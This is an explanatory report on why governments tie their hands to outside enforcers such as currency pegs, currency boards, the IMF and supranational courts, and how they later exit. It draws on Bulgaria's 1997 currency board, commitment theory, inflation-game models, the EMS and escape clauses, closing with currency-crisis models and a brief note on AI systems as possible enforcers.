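# How nations tie their hands to outside enforcers and how they later leave

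## What it means for a nation to tie its hands

Governments sometimes give an authority outside the country some of the power to hold them to a promise. They do this mostly when people no longer put much trust in their word. By early 1997, Bulgaria's prime minister had said that no more banks would close and the state had guaranteed every deposit, but few people believed either assurance. By March, prices were rising at an annualized rate above 2,000 percent. On 5 June, parliament wrote a new monetary system into law. From 1 July, the central bank exchanged leva at a fixed rate of 1,000 to the Deutsche mark, the currency of low-inflation Germany, and could create money only if it had the foreign reserves to back it. Inflation fell to around 20 percent in 1998 and 2.6 percent in 1999 (Enoch and Gulde 2026, *Bulgaria's Path to the Euro*). The system lasted until Bulgaria adopted the euro on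 1 January 2026.

It is hard to say how much of the recovery the new law produced. Prices began to settle before it took effect, after voters had elected a government they trusted more. Eleven of the weakest banks had already closed, and hyperinflation had shrunk the value of the central bank's debts in leva so much that its reserves could cover them. Enoch and Gulde, who worked on the stabilization at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), mention all of this and still give the law a large share of the credit.

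Economists and political scientists call what Bulgaria did tying hands, which means giving up a future choice, or making it harder to make, so that others believe a promise now. An outside enforcer is an authority beyond the government's own institutions that applies or polices the commitment. Credibility is how strongly others expect the government to keep its promise. It shows in the wages workers ask for, the prices firms set, the interest lenders charge and the amount investors put in.

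### Ulysses and the house buyer

The usual image for self-binding comes from Homer. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths, so he tells his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore anything he says until the ship is past. The theorist Jon Elster built an account of self-binding around this story. In *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), he grants that people nearly always do better with more options, except when they expect passion to overtake them, expect their preferences to change, or face time inconsistency, where the best plan today will no longer be the best choice when it is time to carry it out. In these cases, they can remove an option, make it more expensive or slower to reach, or avoid learning that it exists.

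Rothwell (2017), in a thesis on constitutions, sets out the five conditions Elster proposed in 1979 for binding oneself. A person must act now to make a particular later decision more likely. The act must not leave every old option open. It must start a causal process in the outside world, so merely deciding to be strong does not count. Binding oneself now must meet less inner resistance than doing the right thing later without help would have met. It must also be an act rather than an omission.

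Bulgaria meets most of these conditions. Hyperinflation probably helped with the fourth, since it left few people with much to defend in the old system. The second is doubtful, because a parliament that passes a law can repeal it. The law did make a change of course slow and public. This is typical of nations, which seldom remove an option outright and more often make it harder to take.

Elster's sailor binds himself for protection from himself, but the economist Thomas Schelling was interested in people who bind themselves to influence someone else. His example in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows both figures, so he won't believe a claim that $16,000 is the buyer's limit. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, a price of $17,000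 would cost him $22,000 in total. That is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to take $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gets the lower price by making one of his own options worse. This works only if the seller can see the bet, and if both sides commit to incompatible prices, there is no sale.

Schelling also saw that the device can fail, because the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. The third party has every reason to accept, since the buyer won't pay more than $16,000 while the bet stands and the third party would otherwise collect nothing. A commitment of this kind moves the negotiation to a new person, and it holds only if that person is hard to reach or has his own reason to refuse, such as a reputation for never renegotiating that is worth more to him than any single bribe. An outside enforcer is in the third party's position, so it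 too might be persuaded to cancel the commitment.

Either story is also hard to apply to a country. The comparison with Ulysses goes back at least to Spinoza, whom Elster quotes in his discussion of constitutions, *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). Spinoza likened kings who tell their judges to disregard unlawful royal orders to Ulysses instructing his crew. But Ulysses was one man with a crew that obeyed him, and the legal essay *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* objects that a people has no such captain before it has a constitution. Elster came to share much of this doubt. By 2000, on Rothwell's account, he thought that constitutions may serve to bind other people, such as political opponents or later generations, at least as much as those who write them. The Harvard Law Review article *Parchment and Politics* raises the practical question of what could serve as the ropes for a political community.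 One answer is to hand enforcement to somebody abroad.

### Paying later, paying first, and having a good name

A government can also try to prove that it is serious by spending money. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, calls this sinking costs and distinguishes it from tying hands by timing. A leader who mobilizes troops, for example, spends the money at the start whatever happens next, whereas a leader who ties his hands suffers later and only if he backs down, for instance because voters punish him for breaking a public pledge. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though doing so brings a greater risk of war.

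Real measures often mix the two kinds of cost, and Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, presents a simple model of a government that faces both when it joins an international body. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government gains 10 by breaking its word to a partner who has trusted it, and the institution can impose a penalty of 4, so cheating is worth 6. A government that gains 8 from cooperation will keep its word, but one that gains only 3 will join, win the partner's trust and then cheat. Martin calls a commitment weak when the penalty deters only some members from cheating. She thinks most international institutions produce weak commitments, and cites a finding that allies break their commitments in wartime about a quarter of the time.

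The partner cannot tell the two governments apart. If it gains *b* by cooperating when the other side honors the agreement and loses *d* when the other side cheats, it should cooperate only when the chance of facing a reliable government is above *d*/(*b* + *d*), which means better than even odds if the two amounts are equal. With a nonrefundable entry cost of 7, the first government still gains 1 by joining. The second would lose 1 by joining and cheating, so it stays out, and the partner can infer that a government that joins is reliable. But an entry cost of 9 would keep out both. In this example, the penalty of 4 ties hands and the entry cost of 7 is the sunk cost.

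Reputation is different from both, because a government can build one without surrendering anything. A central bank that has kept inflation low for thirty years remains free to raise it tomorrow, and people trust it because of its record. It can then stake its reputation on a new promise, which Schelling regarded as a strong form of commitment provided the public can observe both the promise and the outcome. Bulgaria's leaders had no such reputation in 1996, so the course open to them was to use someone else's. In *How to Operationalize an Exchange Rate Peg*, an IMF guide for central banks, Hiraki and Rhouzlane (2026) describe a country that fixes its currency to another's as giving up its own monetary policy to "borrow" the other country's credibility.

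### The outside enforcers

Three monetary arrangements come up repeatedly, and the IMF's *Classification of Exchange Rate Arrangements and Monetary Policy Frameworks*, as it stood in 2006, ranks them by how much control they leave to national authorities. A peg is a government's promise to hold its currency at a fixed rate against another, with no commitment to keep that rate forever. A currency board, which Bulgaria chose, is a peg fixed by law under which the authorities issue domestic money only if foreign reserves back it. This largely prevents the central bank from lending to the government or rescuing banks, although Bulgaria kept a small reserve for bank emergencies. Dollarization replaces the national currency with a foreign one, usually the US dollar, and gives up monetary policy completely. The Bundesbank's list of the world's currency arrangements puts Ecuador, El Salvador and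 Panama in this last group.

Hiraki and Rhouzlane count 81 economies with pegs in the broad sense, meaning that they guide monetary policy by an exchange rate. Of these, 38 are tied to the dollar and 25 to the euro. The other enforcers use law or loans. A supranational court, such as the Court of Justice of the European Union, rules on obligations that its member states share. An arbitration tribunal hears foreign investors' claims against a state under a treaty or contract. The IMF attaches policy conditions to its loans.

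| Outside enforcer | What the state hands over | What the enforcer can do by itself | What the state still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign central bank, under a peg | Freedom to set interest rates to suit its own economy | Set interest rates for the anchor currency; it usually has no duty to defend the peg | Hold reserves, trade currency at the promised rate, keep interest rates in line |
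| Foreign central bank, under a currency board | The above, and the power to create money without foreign backing | The same as under a peg | Keep the law in force and exchange currency on demand |
| Foreign central bank, under dollarization | Its own currency and all monetary policy | Control interest rates and the supply of the currency | Finance its budget, supervise its banks, refrain from issuing a new currency |
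| Supranational court | The last word on what the shared law means | Declare a breach and, in the EU, impose fines in cases brought before it | Change its laws, pay, and have its own courts apply the rulings |
| Arbitration tribunal | The right to have only its own courts judge an investor's claim | Hear the case and award compensation, even if the state stays away | Pay; otherwise the investor must ask courts to seize state property |
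| IMF | Some choice over budgets, credit and reserves while the loan runs | Withhold the next instalment or refuse a new loan | Pass the laws and carry out the policies |

The monetary rows are unusual because the foreign central bank hardly enforces anything. The US Federal Reserve sets interest rates for the United States and takes no part in defending the Hong Kong dollar, which has had a fixed link to the US dollar since 1983. Hong Kong's own monetary authority defends the link, with reserves that Hiraki and Rhouzlane put at almost twice the money it has to back. The foreign bank supplies a standard that the pegging government cannot alter, and anyone can use it to check each day whether that government is keeping its promise.

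The IMF is more active but depends just as much on the borrower. In July 1996 it approved a programme for Bulgaria that quickly went off track. By that autumn it had decided to support another only if the country adopted a currency board. The IMF could refuse to lend, but Bulgaria's parliament had to pass the law establishing the board, which it did on 5 June 1997.

### Ways of leaving

The last column of the table is never empty, so a state can always stop doing its part. Open exit means formally withdrawing from, repealing or denouncing the commitment. To denounce a treaty is to give the notice that ends it. Bulgaria ended its currency board openly but, unusually, moved to a tighter commitment. According to Enoch and Gulde's *From Hyperinflation to the Euro* (2025), many Bulgarians were sad to see the board go.

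Quiet exit means keeping a commitment in name while evading it, reinterpreting it or not applying it. A government may stay in a treaty but leave an award unpaid, or accept a court's authority in general but disregard a particular ruling. Elster expected something like this wherever the rules are too rigid. Rothwell reports him arguing that if people cannot amend a constitution, its unworkable parts may fall into disuse. Quiet exit is much harder to count than open exit, so tallies of withdrawals probably understate how often commitments lapse.

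The remaining route, exit forced by markets, applies mainly to currencies. To hold a peg while money can move freely, a country has to offer roughly the anchor country's interest rate plus a premium for risk. If the anchor rate is 3 percent and investors want 2 points for the risk, the domestic rate has to be about 5. At 4 percent, money leaves, and the central bank must sell reserves to hold the exchange rate, which it cannot do indefinitely. Controls on the movement of money do not remove the danger. *The Advantage of Tying One's Hands* (Giavazzi and Pagano, 1988) describes a slower drain in which a country with higher inflation than its partners prices its goods out of foreign markets, runs trade deficits and eventually uses up its reserves. The government may then repeal the peg by ordinary law, as Argentina did in 2002, so a record of legal acts alone would show an open exit even though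 markets forced it.

Some proposals would have advanced AI systems enforce agreements among people or states, but nobody has yet observed an enforcer of that kind. The closest precedent is governments that were not trusted and gave outsiders they did not control a role in enforcing their promises. Their history can help show why a party would accept such an enforcer, whether others believe the promise more as a result, and what the party does when the commitment starts to hurt it. It may be a poor guide in one respect, since every enforcer in the table relies on the bound state to do some of the work, and a sufficiently capable AI system might not. Because the kinds of evidence differ a good deal in what they can establish, the report covers them separately, in this order: formal theory, experiments, case histories, legal texts and rulings, cross-country statistics, and historical comparison.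 It then turns to the argument about AI.

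## Theory: why a government would borrow credibility from abroad

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government may need to bind itself even when its aims never change and match those of its citizens. Suppose a government would rather nobody built houses on a certain flood plain, and it announces that it will never pay for dams there. People know that once the houses are standing, protecting them will be worth the expense. So they build, and the government puts up the dams, even though nobody was weak-willed or misinformed.

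Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, in each period, it is the best choice given what people have already done and that policymakers will keep choosing the same way. The best overall plan often fails this test because part of its value comes from what people do beforehand when they expect it to be followed. Patents are another of their examples. Once an invention exists, society gains most by letting anyone copy it, but inventors who expected this would invent less. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, finds that in such cases people's present decisions depend on the policy they expect and also affect others.

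### The inflation game

Workers and firms usually agree on wages before they know how fast prices will rise. If prices then rise faster than they expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more. Surprise inflation also shrinks the real value of government debt. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, reckoned that one point of it was worth about $10 billion to the US government in 1981, when the public debt was around $1 trillion. Against this, inflation does harm of its own, and they assume that each further point hurts more than the last. If π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected, the government's payoff in a given year is

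*c*(π − πᵉ) − (*a*/2)π²

where *c* is the value of a point of surprise and *a* reflects how much inflation hurts. Let *c* be 10 and *a* be 1, which are invented values.

People first form an expectation of inflation, and the government then chooses the actual rate. Since πᵉ is already fixed, one more point of inflation always adds 10 to the payoff. It also subtracts an amount about equal to the rate already reached, which is small at 1 percent and about 10 at 10 percent. The government therefore stops at 10 percent (*c*/*a* in general), whatever people expected. People can work this out, so they expect 10 percent, there is no surprise, and the payoff is −50. Economists call this outcome discretion.

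If something held the government to a promise of zero inflation, people would expect zero and the payoff would be 0. Without that constraint, people don't believe the promise, because if they did, the government could break it and get 10 × 10 − 50, or +50. The government also can't solve the problem just by delivering zero inflation. If people still expect 10 percent, wages rise by 10 percent while prices stay flat, firms cut jobs, and the payoff is −100.

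Some economists doubt that central banks face this temptation. McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, argues that a central bank can respond to booms and slumps without letting average inflation drift up, even if nothing binds it. Alan Blinder argued in 1997 that policymakers do not in fact try to push output above its natural level. If they are right, *c* is close to zero at a well-run central bank, and its country has little reason to borrow credibility from abroad. Their objection seems weaker for a government that prints money to cover its own debts, because it gains directly from surprise inflation.

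### Remedies at home

The obvious remedy is a reputation for keeping promises. Barro and Gordon suppose that if the government breaks its promise one year, people expect 10 percent inflation the next year and then trust it again. Breaking a promise of zero inflation gains the government 50 now and loses it 50 a year later. Any government that gives next year less than full weight will break that promise, so people never believe it. But if *q* is the weight the government puts on next year, it can credibly promise inflation as low as (*c*/*a*)(1 − *q*)/(1 + *q*). This is about 0.5 percent when *q* is 0.9 and 3.3 percent when *q* is 0.5, and it approaches 10 percent as *q* falls toward zero.

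Reputation therefore helps patient governments most. Barro and Gordon expect *q* to be low in wartime, and it is presumably low for a cabinet that may not last the year. The result also depends on how long the punishment lasts. If people withheld their trust for longer, they could hold the government to lower inflation, but Barro and Gordon admit they have no satisfactory way to determine how long people would withhold it.

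Kenneth Rogoff proposed a different remedy in 1985, which was to appoint a conservative central banker, meaning one who dislikes inflation more than the government does. If the appointee's *a* is 2.5, inflation is 4 percent and the payoff by the government's own measure is −8. Such a banker lowers average inflation but responds less well to shocks (Bilbiie 2006, *Deus ex machina*). Later economists tried to avoid this trade-off with contracts that penalize the central bank for excess inflation.

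All of this works only if people believe that the government will leave the central banker alone. They may have reason to doubt this, since Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025) find in *(In)dependent Central Banks* that appointments of governors became more political after reforms meant to insulate them. In *Checks and Balances, Private Information, and the Credibility of Monetary Commitments*, Keefer and Stasavage argue that central bank independence binds a government better where several political actors can veto a change, but that the number of such actors doesn't affect the credibility of an exchange-rate peg. On that view, a government that nobody at home can block has the most reason to borrow credibility from abroad.

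### What a peg adds

Members of the European Monetary System (EMS), which began in 1979, kept their exchange rates within agreed bands and occasionally changed the agreed rates (realignments). Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, followed its own low-inflation policy, and the other members largely had to adapt. Giavazzi and Pagano asked why inflation-prone countries such as Italy would submit to this.

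Their answer starts with exporters. They assume that a floating currency falls as domestic prices rise, so a country's goods cost foreigners no more than before. Under a peg the currency cannot fall, so each percentage point of inflation above the partners' rate makes the country's goods one percent more expensive abroad. Between 1978 and 1986, Danish labour costs rose by 9 percent and Italian labour costs by 11 percent relative to Germany's, after adjusting for exchange rates. The peg therefore gives a government that cares about its exporters a new and publicly visible reason to hold inflation down.

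In their case with no realignments, and with the partners' inflation at zero, a point of competitiveness, once lost, is lost for good. If the government values a point at 0.3 a year (*h*) and discounts the future at 5 percent a year (ρ), losing it permanently lowers its payoff by *h*/ρ = 0.3/0.05 = 6. An extra point of surprise inflation still brings a gain of 10, but the damage to exporters offsets 6 of that. The government now stops at 4 percent, where the remaining gain of 4 equals the direct harm from a further point of inflation. People know about the damage to exporters, so they expect 4 percent. The year's payoff is −8 from inflation and −24 from lost competitiveness (4 points at 6 each), a total of −32, compared with −50 under discretion.

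The government is better off even though it incurs the added penalty every year. In general the yearly gain is (*h*/ρ)²/2*a*, which is 18 here, so a harsher penalty helps more. With *h*/ρ at 3, the payoff improves only to −45.5. At 9, inflation falls to 1 percent and the payoff is −9.5, because there is little inflation left to penalize. Similarly, Schelling's house buyer never expected to pay his forfeit.

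The government gains only if people believe the peg will hold. If it pegs and people go on expecting 10 percent, it will still choose 4 percent, but wages will have risen too fast and the payoff will be −92, which is worse than having no peg. Giavazzi and Giovannini (1988), in *Can the European Monetary System Be Copied Outside Europe?*, describe the recession that follows when a central bank tightens before people believe it. They expect the recession to be longer and harsher the more slowly expectations adjust.

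| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of zero, kept | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Promise of zero, believed and broken | 0 | 10 | +50 |
| Discretion | 10 | 10 | −50 |
| Zero inflation that nobody expected | 10 | 0 | −100 |
| Conservative central banker, believed | 4 | 4 | −8 |
| Peg, believed | 4 | 4 | −32 |
| Peg, not believed | 10 | 4 | −92 |

In the table, the conservative banker and the peg both bring inflation to 4 percent, but the banker does it without hurting exporters. David Begg, in a comment published with Giavazzi and Pagano's article, noted that they never explain why a country would choose the peg over this domestic solution. The best explanation is probably that a distrusted government cannot make anyone believe in its banker, so its real choice is between −32 and −50.

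### Conditions on the gain

Giavazzi and Pagano acknowledge that trade deficits slowly drain a country's reserves, so it must eventually drop out unless realignments restore its competitiveness. They therefore consider more generous terms, under which the country's goods start out cheap enough to earn surpluses that cover the later deficits. In the example, these terms cancel the 24 and raise the payoff to −8.

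But the country must have no influence over those terms. If it could get a larger devaluation by inflating more, inflation would no longer hurt its exporters, and the country would be back at 10 percent and −50. Begg doubted that the partners would happen to grant just the right amount. In practice, high-inflation members of the EMS never won devaluations large enough to make their goods cheap in this sense.

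Realignments that only return the country to its starting point have a different weakness. As one approaches, the government knows it will soon recover any competitiveness it loses, so it lets inflation rise gradually, reaching the full 10 percent on the day of the realignment. Less frequent realignments give better results. In a second published comment, Maurice Obstfeld pointed out that, by this logic, the best EMS would ban them altogether. He thought the model needed something to make devaluation useful, such as economic shocks, and warned that expectations of a devaluation may trigger a speculative attack.

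Giavazzi and Pagano also show that a country can gain from temporary membership while it lasts, assuming everybody knows when it will end. They rule out in a footnote that the government could leave early by surprise and inflate without losing competitiveness, because it probably could not keep such a move secret.

The permanent peg in the example shows how much that assumption matters. If the government left without warning while people expected 4 percent inflation, and then inflated by 10, it would get +10 that year instead of the −32 from staying. After that it would get −50 a year, which is 18 worse than under the peg. At a discount rate of 5 percent, those later losses are worth roughly 350, so a patient government would stay at first. But its goods become 4 points more expensive every year under the peg, and leaving would reverse the whole increase. On these numbers, leaving would become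 the better choice after about thirteen years.

The peg also suits only some countries. Suppose that *c* is 2, so a floating currency would bring inflation of 2 percent and a payoff of −2. With the same penalty of 6, and entry terms that keep the peg sustainable, the government would aim for prices that fall by 4 percent a year, and its payoff would drop to −8. Giavazzi and Pagano find a sure gain only where the temptation to inflate is greater than the discounted penalty. Similarly, Arvai and Gabriel (2024) find in *Gains from Commitment* that less credible countries benefit more from pegging. This suggests that a country may outgrow its peg. In *Pegging the exchange rate to gain monetary policy credibility*, Davis and Fujiwara model a central bank that loosens its peg as people come to trust it in its own right.

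The effects on Germany, the anchor country, receive less attention. Obstfeld describes a model in which the anchor country loses from the arrangement. When other countries peg to the mark, the Bundesbank can expand the money supply without the mark falling against their currencies, so it has less reason to avoid inflation and Germany ends up with more of it. Giavazzi and Giovannini also think the country lending its reputation tends to suffer higher inflation. An anchor country that noticed this might want to discourage other countries from pegging, or at least would have little reason to help them.

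### Does delegation only move the temptation?

Obstfeld ended his comment by asking why a government that cannot commit itself to low inflation at home should be able to commit itself to the rules of the EMS. McCallum later generalized the objection, arguing that a contract between a government and its central bank will "merely relocate" the motive for breaking the promise, because the government must decide whether to keep the contract. If people expect zero inflation because of the contract, the government could gain its 50 by breaking the contract, and people can see that as well as they saw the original temptation. The same objection applies to a peg as long as the government can devalue.

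Others have formalized this argument. Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, shows that delegation does not solve the problem if the government can freely change it. Making changes costly improves poor outcomes but makes the best policy less credible. One likely reason is that a government with a tolerable fallback has less to fear from losing its reputation. Bilbiie goes further, arguing that the government would not choose the ideal contract in the first place, because the contract that suits its incentives produces the same inflation as discretion. In Bilbiie's model, costs of changing the contract only postpone the problem unless the government is infinitely averse to changing it.

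Economists who defend delegation mostly accept the logic but argue that delegation is harder to abandon than a bare promise. Giavazzi and Giovannini, who say there is no accepted explanation of why exchange-rate targets should be more credible than others, point to what else a country would lose by leaving the EMS. The European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union, set common farm prices and converted them into each currency, so a large change in exchange rates disrupted trade in food. After France devalued and Germany revalued in 1969, the members temporarily suspended the free market in cereals, and by 1974 a German farmer selling butter to Italy received a subsidy of 28.3 percent of the price. Farming absorbed 90 percent of the EEC budget in the early 1970s. Many people would have seen leaving the EMS as a retreat from European cooperation as a whole.

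This is a convincing account of why EMS members had so much to lose by leaving, but it also limits what other countries can learn from the system. Giavazzi and Giovannini conclude that the United States, Europe and Japan could not copy the EMS among themselves because they had no comparable bargain to lose. A country that pegs its currency on its own, with nothing else at stake, gets less protection. Bulgaria was somewhere in between because it risked losing IMF support.

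Delay can help even if leaving carries no penalty. In *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, Giordani and Spagnolo (2001) reply to McCallum that political institutions can make a delegation contract slow to renegotiate, reduce the gain from renegotiating, or prevent it altogether. They give the European Central Bank as an example of credible delegation. If repeal takes a year of open debate, workers and firms will raise their expectations to 10 percent before the government can act, so it ends up with −50 instead of +50. But delay removes only the gains that depend on surprise, so a government that wants to leave for lasting reasons, such as high unemployment, can wait the year. An ordinary peg also imposes little delay, because the government can usually devalue overnight.

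A peg's visibility is probably its clearest advantage over a domestic promise. Herrendorf (1997) explains in *Importing Credibility through Exchange Rate Pegging* that under a floating currency, inflation depends partly on events the authorities do not control, so the public cannot be sure whether they cheated. People who forgive high inflation invite more of it, but withdrawing their trust will sometimes punish an honest central bank. With a peg, they only have to look at the exchange rate. The political scientist Lawrence Broz similarly contrasts pegs with central bank independence, which outsiders find hard to monitor. He expects countries with less transparent political systems to favor pegs because they are more visible.

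Stokey describes a drawback of this visibility. A country that pegs takes on the unpredictable part of the anchor country's inflation, so its own prices may fluctuate more than under a target for money growth. She draws on a model by Atkeson and Kehoe, in which a central bank that could commit would choose whichever instrument controls inflation more tightly. One that cannot commit prefers the exchange rate even if its control is somewhat looser, because it never loses its reputation by accident. The peg strengthens reputation but does not replace it. If a government has no good reputation to lose, or does not expect to be in office when the loss is felt, the public will see it break the peg but be unable to do much about it.

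### Politicians who prefer free hands

The argument so far assumes that the government is a single actor that wants the best for the country. But governments also want to win elections, and *The Disadvantage of Tying Their Hands* (Milesi-Ferretti 1995) shows that this can lead a party with a good record on inflation to oppose a fixed exchange rate. If voters trust the governing party to keep inflation low and distrust its opponent, the governing party wins votes on the issue. A peg would restrain whoever governs next, so the opponent would look safer. The governing party may therefore leave the currency floating even though a peg would lower inflation.

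It also has a reason to do the opposite if it expects to lose office, because a peg will restrain its successor. Obstfeld suggests that President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing may have had this in mind when France joined the EMS. Stokey gives a more public-spirited version of the motive. In her model, a simple rule that is hard to change becomes worthwhile once short-sighted or incompetent governments are likely enough, even though it hampers good ones a little.

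The party with the worse record on inflation can have the stronger electoral reason to peg the currency, because a peg takes away its opponent's best issue. A government's decision to peg may therefore be weak evidence of how much it dislikes inflation.

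## Theory: planned escape clauses and exits forced by markets

A government that pegs its currency without an escape clause has to hold the rate even through unforeseen wars, bank failures and slumps. An escape clause lets it suspend the commitment under stated conditions, so it does not have to hold the rate through the worst of these crises. But people who know about the clause may act as if the government is about to use it.

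Flood and Isard (1989), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, argue that a policy rule should have an escape clause because nobody fully understands the economy. If economists don't know what shocks may come or how likely they are, they cannot write a rule that covers them all, and a government in a crisis cannot wait for them to learn enough to write a better one. Flood and Isard therefore favor a simple rule that outsiders can check, combined with discretion in rare cases. Susanne Lohmann applied a similar idea to central banks in 1992. In her model, the government appoints a conservative central banker but can overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty. The banker ignores the government's wishes when shocks are small and gives way when they are extreme, just enough that the government never needs to overrule.

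### What an exit is worth

A worked example can show when leaving a peg helps. Let *u* be a shock that makes the peg painful, such as a collapse in exports, and let *e* be the devaluation, in percent, that people already expect. Expected devaluation hurts because workers ask for higher wages and lenders for higher interest. Holding the peg costs the government (*u* + *e*)²/2. If it leaves, it devalues by half of *u* + *e*, which removes half the strain. The remaining strain costs (*u* + *e*)²/8 and the inflation from the devaluation costs the same, for a total of (*u* + *e*)²/4. Leaving also adds an exit cost of 4 for harms such as the political damage from breaking a public promise. These numbers are invented, but the costs have the same form as those in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (Obstfeld, 1991).

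Leaving saves (*u* + *e*)²/4, so the government leaves when *u* + *e* is greater than 4. If nobody expects a devaluation, the government leaves only if the shock is greater than 4.

Suppose the shock is 6 in one year out of ten and zero in the others, and people agree on wages before they know which kind of year is coming. A government that can never leave suffers a loss of 18 in the bad year, or 1.8 a year on average. If it can leave, it devalues by about 3 percent in the bad year, so people expect a devaluation of about 0.3 percent on average every year. That expectation makes ordinary years slightly worse, but the average loss falls to about 1.4, even with the full exit cost included.

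An exit without a cost is not the best arrangement either. The government would then devalue a little even in ordinary years, to offset the wage rises people had demanded in advance, and the average loss would be about 1.2. Whether this is better or worse than the escape clause depends on who bears the exit cost. If only politicians bear it, the country's average loss under the clause is about 1.0 a year, the lowest of the three. Obstfeld stresses that a cost that falls on everybody cannot by itself give the government the right incentives, so he suggests a penalty like a salary cut for policymakers, with the money staying in the public budget. The case for some exit cost would probably be stronger if the government were also tempted by surprise inflation, as in Barro and Gordon's model.

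If the cost were as high as 20, the government in the example would hold the peg even in the bad year, as it would under a rigid rule. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, think a key reason policymakers hold back from strong commitments is that the stronger the commitment, the more it costs to deviate from it.

An escape clause also works better if people can verify the emergency. Otherwise they will suspect that the government is using a mild recession as an excuse, and they will raise *e* in later years. They also need reason to expect the government to return to the rule, because without that a suspension looks the same as a repeal.

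### Gold and tariffs

Governments on the gold standard promised to exchange their currencies for gold at a fixed price. Michael Bordo and Finn Kydland argued in 1995 that this worked as a contingent rule. A government could suspend payments in gold during a war, and people expected it to resume them at the old price afterwards. Britain suspended payments in 1797, during its war with France, and resumed them in 1821. The United States suspended them during the Civil War and resumed them in 1879. Both returned to the old price. Lenders who trusted this pattern could buy wartime bonds without fearing repayment in permanently cheaper money.

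The arrangement had all three features. Everybody could see whether there was a war, returning to the old price usually required years of deflation, and people knew from that price exactly what to expect.

But the gold standard was a rule mainly in hindsight. Fischer (1988), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Monetary Policy*, points out that countries left and rejoined at their own discretion. Under the informal "rules of the game", a central bank losing gold should tighten credit, but a study he cites of eleven countries between 1880 and 1914 found that central banks mostly did not reinforce the effect of gold flows in this way. Fischer still thinks the gold standard came closer to a rule than later systems because central banks had one clear aim, to keep the currency convertible at a fixed price, and could usually achieve it.

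Britain also had an informal escape clause in its banking law. The Bank Act of 1844 strictly limited the notes the Bank of England could issue without gold behind them. According to Fischer, the Bank lent freely and exceeded the limit in several crises, and parliament typically excused it later with an act of indemnity. Robert Peel, the prime minister who introduced the law, had accepted that somebody might have to use discretion in a crisis. Having to ask parliament for a pardon presumably deterred the Bank from exceeding the limit casually, and the limit stayed in the law.

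Returning to the rule became harder in the twentieth century. Britain went back to gold at the prewar price in 1925, endured high unemployment and left again in 1931. *Why Clashes Between Internal and External Stability Goals End in Currency Crises* (Bordo and Schwartz, 1996) covers such conflicts from 1797 to 1994.

Trade agreements set out their escape clauses in much more detail. Under the World Trade Organization's rules on safeguards, a country may raise a tariff above its agreed level when a surge of imports seriously injures a domestic industry, or threatens to. It must investigate first, relax the measure gradually and normally end it within four years, or eight at most. It should also offer compensation to the exporting countries, which may eventually retaliate if they get none. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued in 2001 that such clauses make agreements easier to reach and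 more durable, because governments cannot predict how much pressure they will face at home. On their account, using the clause must be burdensome enough that governments save it for the worst pressure, but not so burdensome that they would rather break the agreement altogether.

Importers may stock up if they expect a temporary tariff, but this doesn't make it much harder for the government to keep the old tariff rate. When people prepare for a devaluation, however, they can force the government to abandon its currency peg.

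### Running out of reserves

Paul Krugman published the first standard model of such an attack in 1979 and restated it in simpler form in *Are Currency Crises Self-Fulfilling?* (1996). In the model, a government covers its budget deficit by having the central bank create money. People don't want to hold the extra money, so they exchange it for foreign currency at the fixed rate, and the central bank's reserves shrink.

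Suppose reserves start at 30 billion and fall by 1 billion a month. Once the peg is gone, continued money creation will cause inflation, and people will want to hold 10 billion less of the currency. If everybody waited, the reserves would run out after 30 months. People would then try to sell 10 billion that the central bank could no longer buy, and the currency would fall suddenly. Anybody who had sold the day before would make a profit. Investors can foresee this, so they sell a day earlier, but then selling a day before that becomes profitable, and so on.

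By this reasoning, the attack comes in month 20, when reserves are down to 10 billion. Investors buy all the remaining reserves at once with exactly the amount of money that people no longer want to hold, so the exchange rate doesn't jump. An earlier attack would fail because the central bank could pay out 10 billion and still have reserves left. The peg therefore collapses while the government still has a third of its original reserves. The attack can look like panic, but investors have calculated correctly and are only bringing forward a collapse that the deficits had made inevitable.

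### When fear is enough

A rich country that can borrow reserves and raise interest rates usually gives up a peg because its government has decided that holding on hurts too much. The outcome may then depend on what people expect. Obstfeld's *Rational and Self-Fulfilling Balance-of-Payments Crises* (1984) showed that even a peg that could last forever may break down if people believe a successful attack would lead to looser policy. His *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features* (1995) links the danger to how much discomfort speculation causes the government, for example when unemployment is already high.

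The worked example gives the same result if investors can see the shock before they act, as they usually can in currency markets.

| Shock (*u*) | Expected devaluation (*e*) | Cost of holding | Cost of leaving | Government's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 4.25 | Hold |
| 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 6.25 | Hold |
| 3 | 0 | 4.5 | 6.25 | Hold |
| 3 | 2 | 12.5 | 10.25 | Leave |
| 5 | 0 | 12.5 | 10.25 | Leave |
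| 5 | 2 | 24.5 | 16.25 | Leave |

With a shock of 3, the government holds the peg if people expect it to hold and leaves if they expect a devaluation of 2 percent. In the second case the currency would actually fall by 2.5 percent. If people forecast the devaluation exactly, they would expect 3 percent and get 3. For any shock between 2 and 4, the peg can either hold or fall, depending on what people expect. Below 2 the peg is safe, and above 4 it falls whatever people expect. If the exit cost were 16 instead of 4, the range would run from 4 to 8. A stronger commitment thus protects the peg against ordinary shocks, but a bad enough slump still exposes it to a self-fulfilling crisis, in which the peg collapses because enough people expect it to.

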